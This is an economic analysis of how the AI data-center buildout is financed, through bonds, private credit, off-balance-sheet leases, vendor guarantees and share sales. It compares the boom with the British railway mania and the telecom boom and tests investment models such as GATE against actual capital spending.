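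When BIS economists predicted this shift in January 2026, they pointed out that the companies' free cash flow, the operating cash flow left after capital spending, had fallen below their capital spending. This meant that capital spending was taking more than half of operating cash flow. The companies had room to borrow because they had much less debt than other American firms.

AI now accounts for a large share of new corporate bonds. The Federal Reserve estimates that by October 2026, borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt that year for advanced computing, about five times the total for 2023 (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026). Such debt made up 31% of new investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023.

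### Borrowing outside the company's accounts

A technology company can also get a data center without issuing bonds. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. Outside investors set up a separate company that builds the data center and borrows most of the money from private credit funds and other institutions. The technology company keeps a minority stake, signs a long lease and may guarantee part of the deal. Its rent pays off the debt, which does not appear in the technology company's accounts. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing", because the technology company owes the rent much as it would owe payments on a bond.

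Private credit funds lend to companies directly and usually hold the loans until they are repaid. Their outstanding loans to AI-related companies rose from almost nothing to more than $200 billion by January 2026, and BIS expects them to reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. These companies include data analytics and cloud software companies, so not all of the money went into data centers.

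AI borrowers paid an average of 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate on these loans, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. BIS finds this hard to reconcile with the high share prices of AI companies, and concludes that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are expecting too much. The loan rates and share prices may conflict less than BIS suggests, because a lender gets the same payments however well AI does. A loan can therefore be of average risk even if the borrower's shares are expensive because of a small chance of enormous profits.

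Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that the large cloud companies' additional computing needs will cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with outside capital paying for more than half. About 60% of the total would be equity and 40% debt. The debt would include $800 billion of private credit, $200 billion of corporate bonds and $150 billion of structured finance, in which investors buy claims on a pool of loans or leases. The five largest builders issued more than $240 billion of bonds in the first 18 months, so the bond projection was far too low.

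The 40% average also understates how much debt the buildings carry. Technology companies mostly buy the chips with their own money, while outside lenders pay for buildings and power, so Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that leverage on these physical assets is often 70% to 80%. A later Van Nieuwerburgh paper, summarized in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, projects $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032. That averages about $1.3 trillion a year, more than twice the five companies' operating cash flow in 2025.

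Estimates of the commitments outside company accounts are larger still. The Fed counts more than $1 trillion of signed leases that haven't started and more than $2 trillion of other contracts and guarantees at Broadcom, Nvidia and the five largest builders. Many of these are take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

The Fed's $3 trillion figure adds up future payments at face value, although $1 billion due in 15 years is worth only about $480 million today at an interest rate of 5%. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) rebuilt the figure from company filings in *How to Read an AI Headline* and found that most of it consists of the companies' own leases and orders, while guarantees for other companies make up only about 4%. An order for next year's chips is mostly capital spending that hasn't happened yet. The total is therefore not equivalent to $3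 trillion of hidden debt, but the commitments do reduce the companies' freedom to cut spending if AI falls short of expectations.

### How Meta's Hyperion deal works

Hyperion is a 2-gigawatt data center project that Meta originally owned alone. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta financed it in 2025:

1. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion and kept 20%.
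2. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion from bond investors in October 2025. The whole project costs about $30 billion, so debt covers roughly 90% of it.
3. Meta agreed to rent the entire campus under five four-year leases, which run from 2029 to 2049. Its rent will pay the interest and repay the debt.
4. Meta can give up all or part of the campus whenever a lease comes up for renewal. The joint venture then sells that part, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum.

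The last step resolves a conflict between Meta, which doesn't know how much computing it will need in the 2040s, and lenders, who don't want to depend on a tenant that might leave after four years.

Suppose Meta leaves when the joint venture still owes $20 billion, and the guaranteed minimum is $22 billion. If the campus sells for $12 billion, Meta pays the $10 billion difference. The lenders get all their money back, and Blue Owl and Meta share the remaining $2 billion. Blue Owl can lose most of its stake if the campus falls in value, but Meta bears any loss below the guaranteed minimum. The lenders lose money only if Meta can't pay or if the guarantee doesn't cover the debt.

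The debt therefore depends mainly on Meta's credit, and Standard & Poor's rated it one notch below Meta's own debt. Still, the joint venture pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on ordinary bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the extra interest, which Meta pays through its rent, comes to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. In return, Meta reports neither the future leases nor the guarantee as a liability, even though it will have to pay one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks this is worth the cost to Meta because investors value it like a software company, and they could stop doing so if it reported a large amount of debt.

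The $30 billion probably doesn't include most of the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's typical costs, the buildings and power for 2 gigawatts would come to $26 billion and the computing equipment to another $56 billion. If most of the chips are excluded, Hyperion's lenders have little direct exposure to falling chip prices, and Meta will need far more money for computing equipment than the $30 billion it raised.

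### When suppliers support their customers

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh doubts that they could finance large data centers on their own. Chip makers and cloud companies have helped by backing them with their own credit. This is a form of vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to, invests in or guarantees its customers.

| Supporter | Who benefits | What the supporter promised |
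|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | CoreWeave, a cloud company | To buy unsold computing capacity through early 2032, in a $6.3 billion deal |
| Broadcom | Lenders to a company that leases chips to Anthropic | To cover the shortfall if Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than the debt |
| Nvidia | SB Energy's data center campus in Ohio | To pay up to $105 billion if tenants become insolvent or fail to pay |
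| Google | Anthropic's data center leases in Kentucky | To back the lease payments |

In the Broadcom deal, which Chicago Booth describes, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a separate company in June 2026 to raise $35 billion. That company buys chips made by Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic, so the debt isn't in Anthropic's accounts. Broadcom's backing let the safest part of the debt pay an interest rate close to Broadcom's own. Investors in the riskier part have to rely on the chips' resale value.

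Lenders are most likely to need Broadcom's promise if AI demand collapses, which is also when it is least reliable. Anthropic might stop paying, used chips would be cheap, and Broadcom's own business would be in trouble too. Chicago Booth compares this with the bond insurers that guaranteed complex debt before the 2008 financial crisis.

Vendor financing can make a sound project possible. Suppose an AI developer could earn $15 million a year from $30 million of chips, but lenders don't know the business well enough to lend. The chip maker knows how much computing the developer's customers are using, and could easily resell the chips. If it guarantees the loan, the developer can buy the chips and repay the loan with revenue from its customers.

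When a chip maker invests in an AI developer that buys its chips, demand can look stronger than it is. Suppose the chip maker invests $10 billion and the developer spends it on chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, but so far it has only exchanged chips for shares in the developer. Whether those shares are worth $10 billion depends on whether other people eventually pay the developer enough for its AI, but the reported sales are the same either way.

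Outsiders often can't tell which case applies. Quartz (2026) reports that BIS found the terms of these circular deals poorly disclosed and warned that companies might pledge the same asset more than once. The supporter may also have other motives. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* that Google's support for the Kentucky leases can also give it rights to the capacity.

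Nvidia rejected the criticism in a November 2025 memo to analysts, saying that it doesn't rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue and that the companies it invests in earn most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that Nvidia is funding its own sales, but it is less convincing about guarantees, which can help customers buy chips without Nvidia lending or investing anything. In November 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle didn't immediately respond when Lichtenberg asked about the Fed's findings.

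### Selling shares

BIS argued in January 2026 that selling new shares might be slow and expensive for AI companies because their share prices were volatile. Large companies were nevertheless selling new shares by the autumn. Meta sold $35 billion of stock in October as part of a $60 billion plan, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026).

Anthropic went public on November 19. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, so the shares offered were only about 5% of the company. Fortune reported that the price fell below $83 within a week but was about 45% above the offer price by December 4. BIS was right about the volatility, but a company keeps the money from new shares even if the price later falls.

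New equity also makes it easier to borrow. If lenders funded 70% of each project, $81 billion of equity could support up to $270 billion of investment, though Anthropic will presumably spend some of the money on other things. Shareholders don't have to be repaid on a schedule, which helps if revenue comes later than the company hopes.

### A stress test of AI debt

Stefan Hepp of Chicago Booth has estimated what would happen if investors lost confidence. He first mapped the debt that pays for AI infrastructure:

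| Type of debt | Estimated amount |
|---|---|
| Bonds of the five largest builders | $520 billion |
| Loans to data center projects | $250 billion |
| Private credit | $200 billion |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion |
| Loans secured by chips and other assets of specialist cloud companies | $35 billion |

Hepp then assumed that investors would sharply reassess the risk of this debt. He calculates that this could reduce the value of AI-related shares by $10 trillion to $14 trillion. Lenders would permanently lose about $60 billion to $140 billion, or 6% to 13% of the $1,065 billion in the table. He expects the strongest companies' bonds to fall in price but not to default. If those bonds cause no permanent losses, the other lenders would lose 11% to 26% of their money.

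Private credit funds and specialized AI lending vehicles would take the first losses. Their money comes from pension plans, endowments, insurers owned by private equity firms, and individual investors. Banks would lose less because borrowers usually have to repay them first. Hepp therefore doesn't expect a repeat of 2008, when heavily indebted banks bore much of the loss.

The estimates are illustrative, and Hepp doesn't say how likely such a shock is. They leave out vendor guarantees, which he considers impossible to measure reliably, and about $675 billion of leases that the five companies have signed but not started. Banks might be more exposed than he estimates. The Fed puts the largest American banks' exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private credit and utilities at close to $1 trillion, though much of this is probably safe.

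Allianz's *The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt* finds a much smaller effect on technology companies. Their borrowing costs would rise by about 0.2 percentage points in what it calls a severe repricing. But share prices fall by 10% in that scenario, which is mild for an AI bust.

How lenders react may matter more for investment than the size of the losses. Hepp expects losses to appear gradually, because many AI lenders don't depend on short-term funding that could be withdrawn at short notice. But the BIS warns that disappointing returns could cause a sudden pullback in financing and a long slump in investment, according to Fortune (2026). Both could be right, because a fund can keep its old loans for years while refusing to make new ones.

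### Whether money was the limit by late 2026

Borrowing had become more expensive by the end of 2026. Judging by Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison with Hyperion, Meta could probably have issued long-term bonds at about 5.6% or less in October 2025. A year later, Meta paid 7.35% and Oracle paid 8.65% on notes due in 2046.

Much of this increase probably had little to do with AI. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), the Fed found that yields on US government bonds had risen significantly since its previous report. The extra yield on investment-grade corporate bonds over government bonds had barely changed and was still below its long-term median. The extra yield on riskier companies' bonds had risen slightly.

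The increase is also small compared with the rent from a chip. A buyer who borrows the full $35,000 price of an H100 chip would pay about $630 a year more in interest if the rate rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the chip would rent for about $26,000 a year. A buyer who expected rents to stay anywhere near that level wouldn't cancel an order because of the increase.

Weaker borrowers face much worse terms. Moltzen reports that at the end of November, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt against default for five years cost $2.3 million up front plus $500,000 a year. Spread evenly over the five years, that is almost 10% of the debt per year, compared with about 3% for Oracle and 1.3% for Nvidia. Private credit may be getting scarcer too. The Fed found that business development companies, a type of fund that lends to smaller firms, were still limiting withdrawals, and that investors were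 taking out more money than they put in.

Two borrowers ran into trouble, but neither case involved lenders refusing to fund a project that was otherwise ready to go. Oracle's bonds, including $18 billion issued in September 2025, fell sharply that autumn after it missed revenue expectations, according to Invezz's *Yes, the AI boom has a balance sheet problem* (2025). Oracle could still borrow a year later, but at a higher cost. The data center company Edged Compute had its debt downgraded after a delay in getting power, so a physical shortage caused its financial problem.

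Money probably wasn't the main limit on the largest companies' investment in late 2026. They could raise tens of billions of dollars in a week, and Amazon's cloud business said its capacity was sold out into 2028. The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026) reports that John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, was not very worried in August about the borrowing because the borrowers had high earnings.

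AI developers and smaller cloud companies were more constrained, because lenders wouldn't fund their projects on similar terms without guarantees from Nvidia, Broadcom and Google. The largest companies are also more constrained than before, because they have used most of their operating cash flow and now need lenders or shareholders to pay for further growth. Even the record $680 billion of AI-related debt issued by October 2026 is less than 3% of the $25 trillion that GATE's planner invests in its first year.

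## Past investment booms as a guide to AI spending

Records of past booms could show modelers who paid for them and what happened afterward. A model could also cap AI spending at the largest share of output that a boom has absorbed, and limit its growth based on how fast spending rose in past booms. Davidson's takeoff model already does a little of this, basing its 22% growth rate for chips partly on munitions output in the Second World War.

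### How much output past booms absorbed

Van Nieuwerburgh averages American investment over each entire boom and compares these averages with a projection for AI. The peak figures in the table are rougher and come from other sources.

| Boom | Average share of American GDP | Peak share |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | About 6% |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | – |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | 2% |
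| Telecom and fiber | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1% to 1.5% |
| AI, projected | 2.8% (2025–2032) | – |

The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky puts the telecom peak at 1% and railroads at 6%, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The venture investor Tunguz gives 1.2% for telecom in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, and Wachter and Wachter give about 1.5%. A modeler who capped investment at the telecom average might set the cap at only about half the level the boom reached.

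The comparison depends even more on which investment is counted as part of the boom. For the same years, Ahamed (2026) counts all information technology investment, which rose from 3% of GDP to nearly 5% and included computers and software that had little to do with fiber. AI's projected share is well above telecom's average. But when BIS economists measured how much investment had risen in each boom relative to GDP, they found that by mid-2025 the AI boom was half as large as the dot-com boom. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were more than five times as large as AI's.

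Researchers also choose which years to average. Van Nieuwerburgh's railroad average covers the crash of 1873 and the slump that followed, as well as the years of rapid building.

The 2.8% for AI is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. It assumes that developers add 200 gigawatts of data center capacity to the roughly 50 gigawatts already installed in the United States. The 200 gigawatts is the most that announced plans could add by 2032, and at $8.2 billion for each 200 megawatts, it would cost $8.2 trillion.

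### Britain's railway mania

The largest private boom with good yearly data is the British railway mania of the 1840s. This table is based on figures from Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*.

| Year | Railway investment, millions of pounds | Share of GDP | Railway revenue per mile, pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,499 |
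| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 1,833 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 1,918 |

Investment rose almost ninefold in three years. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) cites other estimates that put the 1847 peak at 6.7% of GDP.

Railways made up half of all British investment in 1847, but they didn't crowd out other investment, which grew from £25 million in 1844 to £44 million. Consumption probably fell in real terms instead. Output minus investment rose by only 8% in those three years, while consumer prices rose by 19%. Railways weren't the only cause, because 1847 was also a famine year in Ireland.

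Almost all the money came from private individuals, who could commit far more than they had because they paid only a small deposit when they bought shares. An investor with £100 could put a £1 deposit on each of 100 shares priced at £20. The investor then owed another £1,900, which the company would call for in installments as it built the line. If the price of a fully paid share rose from £20 to £21, a part-paid share would be worth about £2, doubling the investor's money. If the price fell to £19, the investor would lose the whole £100.

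Campbell (2011) finds in *Bubbles and Leverage* that deposits during the railway boom averaged less than 10% of what shareholders would eventually owe. At the peak, the stock market listed almost 200 new railways, but their combined deposits could have paid for fewer than 20. Campbell also finds that share prices fell substantially in weeks when companies called for more money. Some shareholders treated the shares as options and stopped paying when a share was worth less than the next installment.

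Railway shareholders who put down a 10% deposit had to pay the other 90% from later income, whereas a project with a 90% loan share gets that money from a lender. Much of the shareholders' money never came. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new railway during the mania, but companies had built only about 4,000 of them by the early 1850s (Odlyzko, 2012, *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*). If AI developers also built half of what they have announced, average investment in Van Nieuwerburgh's projection would fall from 2.8% of GDP to 1.4%, below the average for the interstate highways.

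British railway share prices peaked in August 1845, but railway investment more than doubled in 1846 and peaked in 1847. Companies kept building because a half-finished line earned nothing, and shareholders preferred a small return to none. A model that ties spending closely to investors' current optimism would wrongly show investment falling in 1846.

By April 1850, railway shares had fallen 66% from their peak. Dividends fell from 7.0% of invested capital in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850, slightly less than the 3% or so that British government bonds paid. Investors had hoped for 10%. Many of the new lines ran through thinly populated districts or competed with existing ones. Campbell and Turner calculate that passengers had no alternative route for 67% of the sections of track in 1843, but for only 18% of those same sections by 1850. In 1850, one company, the York and North Midland, earned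 10.1% on the equity in its older lines and lost 0.3% on the equity in those it added during the mania.

Historians disagree about why so many people invested in such poor projects. Odlyzko blames a collective delusion, because investors could have seen from published traffic figures that demand would be too low. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) finds that very few investors were naive and that railway insiders invested a lot of their own money. Both explanations can be right, since experienced investors can share a delusion.

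Campbell and Turner also argue that established railways had good reason to expand, since rivals would otherwise have built the lines and larger companies earned better returns in 1850 than smaller ones. McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, replies that the established railways started the expansion themselves. In either case, part of the 7.3% came from companies defending their territory, which GATE's planner never has to do.

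The railway mania may still have been good for Britain. Hardly any lines went bankrupt, nearly all stayed in service, and Odlyzko thinks passengers and shippers probably gained more than shareholders lost.

### The telecom boom

Capital spending by American telecom service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, or by about 21% a year. Spending rose much more slowly than in the British railway mania, but the forecasts behind it were more exaggerated. Executives and officials often repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a rate that would produce about 25,000-fold growth in four years. For most of the boom, traffic was doubling about once a year, which produces 16-fold growth over the same period.

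Telecom companies laid fiber for the higher traffic forecast while engineers were learning to send many more signals through each strand, so even rapid traffic growth needed less new fiber than expected. In 2002, the companies were using only 2.7% of their fiber. Better algorithms could similarly reduce demand for AI chips, although customers might respond to cheaper AI by using much more of it.

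Equipment makers helped pay for the boom by lending to their customers. Lucent, one of the largest, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telecom company that was building its network with Lucent's equipment. Winstar depended on new loans, and it filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend more. Lucent lost both the customer and much of the money it had lent.

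Loans like these make the telecom peak a poor measure of how much independent investors were willing to fund. Recorded investment was also overstated, because WorldCom, a long-distance carrier, booked about $3.8 billion of running costs as capital spending. WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in American history at the time. Global Crossing, which had laid fiber across the oceans, had gone bankrupt six months earlier.

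The two booms ended differently partly because of how companies had financed them. British railways had raised money mainly by selling shares, so when revenue disappointed, they paid lower dividends. Many telecom companies had borrowed heavily and defaulted when revenue fell short. The largest AI builders have much stronger earnings than Winstar did, but their shift from cash to debt makes their finances somewhat more like those of the telecom companies.

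The size of an investment boom seems to be a poor guide to how much the wider economy suffers when it ends. BIS looked at six booms since the 1970s, each lasting six to eleven years. On average, economic growth was more than one percentage point lower in the year after a boom than during it. The largest drop followed the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to GDP. BIS also found little evidence that booms raised growth over the following five years.

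### What wars show about redirecting output

Governments have shifted output to new uses much faster than investors have. In 1814, the British government spent £107 million in an economy that produced about £300 million. Supporters of the railway mania often argued that if Britain could spend over £100 million a year fighting Napoleon, it could surely spend as much on railways 30 years later, when it was richer.

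They may have been right that Britain could afford it, but that did not mean enough passengers would buy tickets. The same objection applies to using wars as a guide to private spending on AI. Tunguz puts American spending on the Second World War at 37.8% of GDP in 1944, up from about 2% for defense in 1940. The government could raise taxes, ration goods and order factories to change what they made, as it did when it stopped civilian car production in 1942. Nobody expected the spending to earn a profit, and much of it went on soldiers' pay and ammunition, which left no capital behind.

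Wartime figures are more useful for modeling a government-run AI program. A state that believed its survival depended on AI might redirect a large part of its economic output within a few years, though it would still have to wait for chip factories and power plants to be built.

GATE's planner also resembles a wartime government more than a group of investors, because it directs all output and nobody can refuse to contribute.

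### How well history can calibrate a model

GATE's planner invests 24% of world output in AI in 2025. That is more than three times the 7.3% peak share of the British railway mania, and a little under two-thirds of the American war effort's share in 1944. If the whole world matched the railway peak, it would spend about $8 trillion a year on AI, a third of GATE's figure. GATE departs even further from past booms in how fast spending grows. The planner raises AI spending about 80-fold in the first year, while British railway investment took three years to rise ninefold.

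The comparison with national booms is generous to GATE in one respect, because a country can borrow from abroad and the world can't.

A cap based on these cases would depend heavily on which ones the modeler included. The highest private share is about 7% if British railways are included, while the highest peak in the table of American booms is 2% if all railways are left out. Comparisons of speed also depend on the choice of cases. A chart by the investment company Vanguard shows AI's share of GDP rising by about 1.1 percentage points in under four years, generally a steeper rise than in four earlier investment cycles, but the British railway share rose by more than six points in three years.

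Booms also tend to become famous because they ended badly. Britain had another railway mania in the 1830s, which historians have mostly neglected. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes it as giant, wildly speculative and profitable for investors. Share prices collapsed early on, but the lines later earned more than government bonds. A decade earlier, Britons had put £43 million into Latin American mines, foreign loans and other ventures, and lost nearly all of it. Someone who knew only that investment was soaring could not have told these booms apart.

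How quickly the assets depreciate also matters. Suppose two industries each invest $100 billion a year. If one buys chips and its stock loses 25% of its value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume for AI, that stock can never exceed $400 billion. If the other builds railways that lose 2.5% a year, its stock can eventually approach $4 trillion. Railway companies could cut spending sharply once they had built the network, but AI companies have to keep spending to maintain their computing power. AI investment could therefore remain a high share of GDP for longer than railway investment did, provided that revenue supports it.

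Unused fiber could also be put to use years later, once traffic had grown, but a chip left idle that long would be out of date. American railroads kept adding track until 1916. Companies eventually abandoned about 63% of their peak mileage, but most of it decades later, after they had lost customers to cars and highways.

None of these booms produced capital that could replace workers in general. Railways took business from stagecoaches and canals, but building them employed about twice as many laborers in Britain in 1847 as the British Army had soldiers. In GATE, AI can eventually do all the work that now earns people about $50 trillion a year, so the possible return is far larger than the 10% that railway investors hoped for. A modeler who caps AI spending at 7.3% of output assumes that investors would commit no larger a share of output to AI than earlier investors did to railways, despite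 the larger possible return.

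## AI capital spending since 2023 compared with model predictions

Company accounts now cover enough of the AI boom to test the models' predictions. Capital spending by the five largest builders of data centers barely changed between 2022 and 2023, then rose about fivefold over the next three years. The table shows this spending in billions of dollars, using Wachter and Wachter's figures up to 2025.

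| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 9 | 7 | 21 | 56 |
| Total | 150 | 226 | 381 | 776–796 |
| Growth | – | 51% | 69% | 104%–109% |

The 2026 figures in the first four rows are the companies' October guidance, as compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The last row shows what Oracle spent in its fiscal year to May 2026, according to *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (Stan, 2026). The new total is somewhat higher than the $755 billion that Wachter and Wachter used in June.

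The guidance looks achievable. The first four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. To meet it, they need to spend about as much in the fourth quarter as they did in the third, when they spent $210 billion. In January, they expected to spend about $640 billion that year.

None of these four has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion together, and *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach the same amount. Oracle expects net capital spending of $70 billion in its fiscal year to May 2027, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文CFO：预计2027财年资本净支出为700亿美元，投资回报具备充分保障*. It kept that guidance in September after spending $28.5 billion in one quarter,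 according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026).

Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies will spend $1,090 billion in 2027, about 39% more than the latest figure for 2026. Spending would therefore keep rising but no longer accelerate.

### What the totals include and miss

The table mixes fiscal and calendar years. Microsoft's figures up to 2025 are for fiscal years that end in June, while its 2026 guidance is for the calendar year, so its increase from $65 billion to $170 billion covers 18 months. Companies also treat leases differently. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the first four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, compared with $219 billion in the table.

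Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all report by calendar year, so they are a cleaner test. Their combined spending grew by 55% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and their guidance implies growth of about 90% in 2026. Growth is accelerating, but the table's figure of more than 100% overstates how much.

Some capital spending by AI companies is not for AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending, and the rest includes spending on warehouses and delivery. The cloud business also serves many customers who don't use AI.

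The totals leave out other AI investment. Meta has committed to pay only 20% of the $41 billion cost of its data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the buildings when they are finished. Microsoft's leases that hadn't yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Oracle's figures leave out chips that its customers supply or pay for in advance, and its $70 billion for fiscal 2027 excludes $20 to $25 billion of customer prepayments and timing differences.

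The totals also leave out some companies entirely, including xAI and several smaller cloud companies. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026, though some of that is for rockets and satellites. Quiroz-Gutierrez's widely quoted total of $828 billion includes SpaceX and omits Oracle, so it isn't comparable with the table. Both the table and the $828 billion total omit Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

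### GATE against the record

GATE's planner invests $25 trillion in 2025, about 66 times as much as the five companies did. That figure covers the whole world and includes research, so it should be compared with a broader measure of actual spending. If all other companies and governments together invested as much as these five, and AI research cost another $240 billion, actual spending would total about $1 trillion, and the planner's investment would still be 25 times as large.

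The predicted timing of spending is also wrong. The planner raises spending about 80-fold in the first year because it already knows everything it will ever know about AI. Actual spending grew slowly at first and then faster.

If the five companies' spending grew by 70% a year, close to the average since 2023, it would reach GATE's figure of $25 trillion around 2033. World output would then be about $162 trillion if it grew by 5% a year in dollars, so AI spending would be 15% of output. In 2032, that share would pass the 7.3% peak of the British railway mania. The calculation shows how far away GATE's figure is, but it is a poor forecast because no private investment boom has come close to 15% of output.

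GATE's prediction of 23% growth in 2027 is harder to judge because it depends on $25 trillion of AI investment that nobody made. Ordinary growth in 2027 would not show what growth would have been with that investment.

### Trends and triggers against the record

Rules of thumb came much closer, but all of the simple ones predicted too little. This table applies several of them to 2026.

| Rule | Five-company spending in 2026 |
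|---|---|
| Same share of American GDP as in 2022 (0.6%) | $189 billion |
| Growth of 25% from 2025, the takeoff model's rate for chips after wake-up | $476 billion |
| Average growth rate from 2023 to 2025 | $607 billion |
| Same growth rate as in 2025 | $642 billion |
| Latest guidance | $776–796 billion |

Extrapolating from 2022 and 2023 alone would have given the worst prediction, because spending fell slightly between those years. The takeoff model has the advantage of predicting a break in the trend. Davidson thought impressive demonstrations would persuade investors before AI earned much money, and spending rose sharply soon after ChatGPT became popular.

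His growth rates were too low, though. In the takeoff model, spending on graphics processors rises about fivefold by 2030, but total capital spending by the five companies had already risen fivefold between 2022 and 2026. It is unclear whether AI has reached the model's wake-up point, but this hardly affects the comparison because the model's growth rates for chips are similar before and after it.

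The takeoff model uses spending to represent a number of chips, so company capital spending is an imperfect comparison. It can overstate growth in chips because it includes buildings and because memory has become more expensive. But AI's share of capital spending has also risen, so the total understates growth in AI spending. If a third of the $155 billion spent in 2022 was for AI, and all other spending stayed constant, AI spending would have grown about 13-fold by 2026. Even if higher prices accounted for half of AI spending in 2026, the real increase would be more than sixfold.

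The 25% rate also makes no allowance for the chips and memory that AI companies have taken over from makers of phones and PCs.

The companies' accounts can't be used to check forecasts of training costs, because they don't show how much any one training run cost. Davidson's path from $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030 implies that the largest training run would cost about $200 million in 2026. In Cotra's best-guess case, spending on the largest run would triple between 2022 and 2026. The fivefold rise in total capital spending isn't a fair test of either forecast, because that money pays for chips that serve customers as well as train models.

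### Why growth accelerated

Repeated good news, long construction times and rising component prices could each make spending accelerate. The companies' statements in 2026 give some support to all three explanations.

Demand for cloud computing has kept growing. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48% in the third quarter, and that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. Microsoft still could not meet all of its demand. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Companies had reason to keep raising their spending plans as they saw results like these every few months.

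Delays and prices have also affected spending. Microsoft cut its guidance for 2026 by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, which probably moves some spending into 2027. Oracle spent more than expected because components cost more and the company sped up projects to earn revenue sooner (Millward, 2026, *Oracle Q4 Earnings*).

A constant growth rate can't produce acceleration. A trigger can explain why growth sped up in 2024, but the takeoff model's spending on chips would then grow at a steady rate, while actual growth increased again in 2025 and 2026. A modeler could add more triggers, but a rule with a new trigger for each year would only describe the data.

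GATE's default version can't explain the acceleration in spending either, because its planner has perfect foresight and never learns that AI is more promising than expected. A planner who learned a little more about AI each year, and had to wait two years for each data center, could produce a spending path closer to the actual one. That planner would also invest much less than $25 trillion at the start.

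### Under-investment or a wrong model

Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for the gap between GATE's predictions and actual spending. Companies may capture only a small part of AI's benefits, and investors may doubt how much work it can automate. Investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes, or be unsure what it will cost to automate physical work. Some explanations are psychological, as people may copy other investors or assume that the future will resemble the past.

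Potlogea and Ho tested only the first two explanations, and the model's planner still invested far more than the companies did. They are wary of adding more obstacles, because a modeler who keeps adding them until the results look sensible has decided the answer in advance. That concern is fair, but leaving obstacles out is also a modeling choice, and it raises the model's investment.

They conclude that the simulations are some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but that this evidence should be weighed against the harm AI development might do. They also accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

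The gap can instead be read mainly as evidence against GATE. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that GATE is roughly right about the value of AI investment. They also think the chance of actual investment being less than a fiftieth of the best amount is only 5% if GATE is right, but 90% if it is wrong. After seeing the actual figures, they should lower the 20% to just over 1%.

The result depends on how investors would behave if GATE were right. If there were a 50% chance that they would still invest this little, because they captured few of the benefits or couldn't raise the money, the 20% would fall only to 12%. The gap makes GATE less credible in both cases. Any evidence of under-investment has to come from the model's assumptions about technology and output. The gap only measures how large the under-investment would be if those assumptions were correct.

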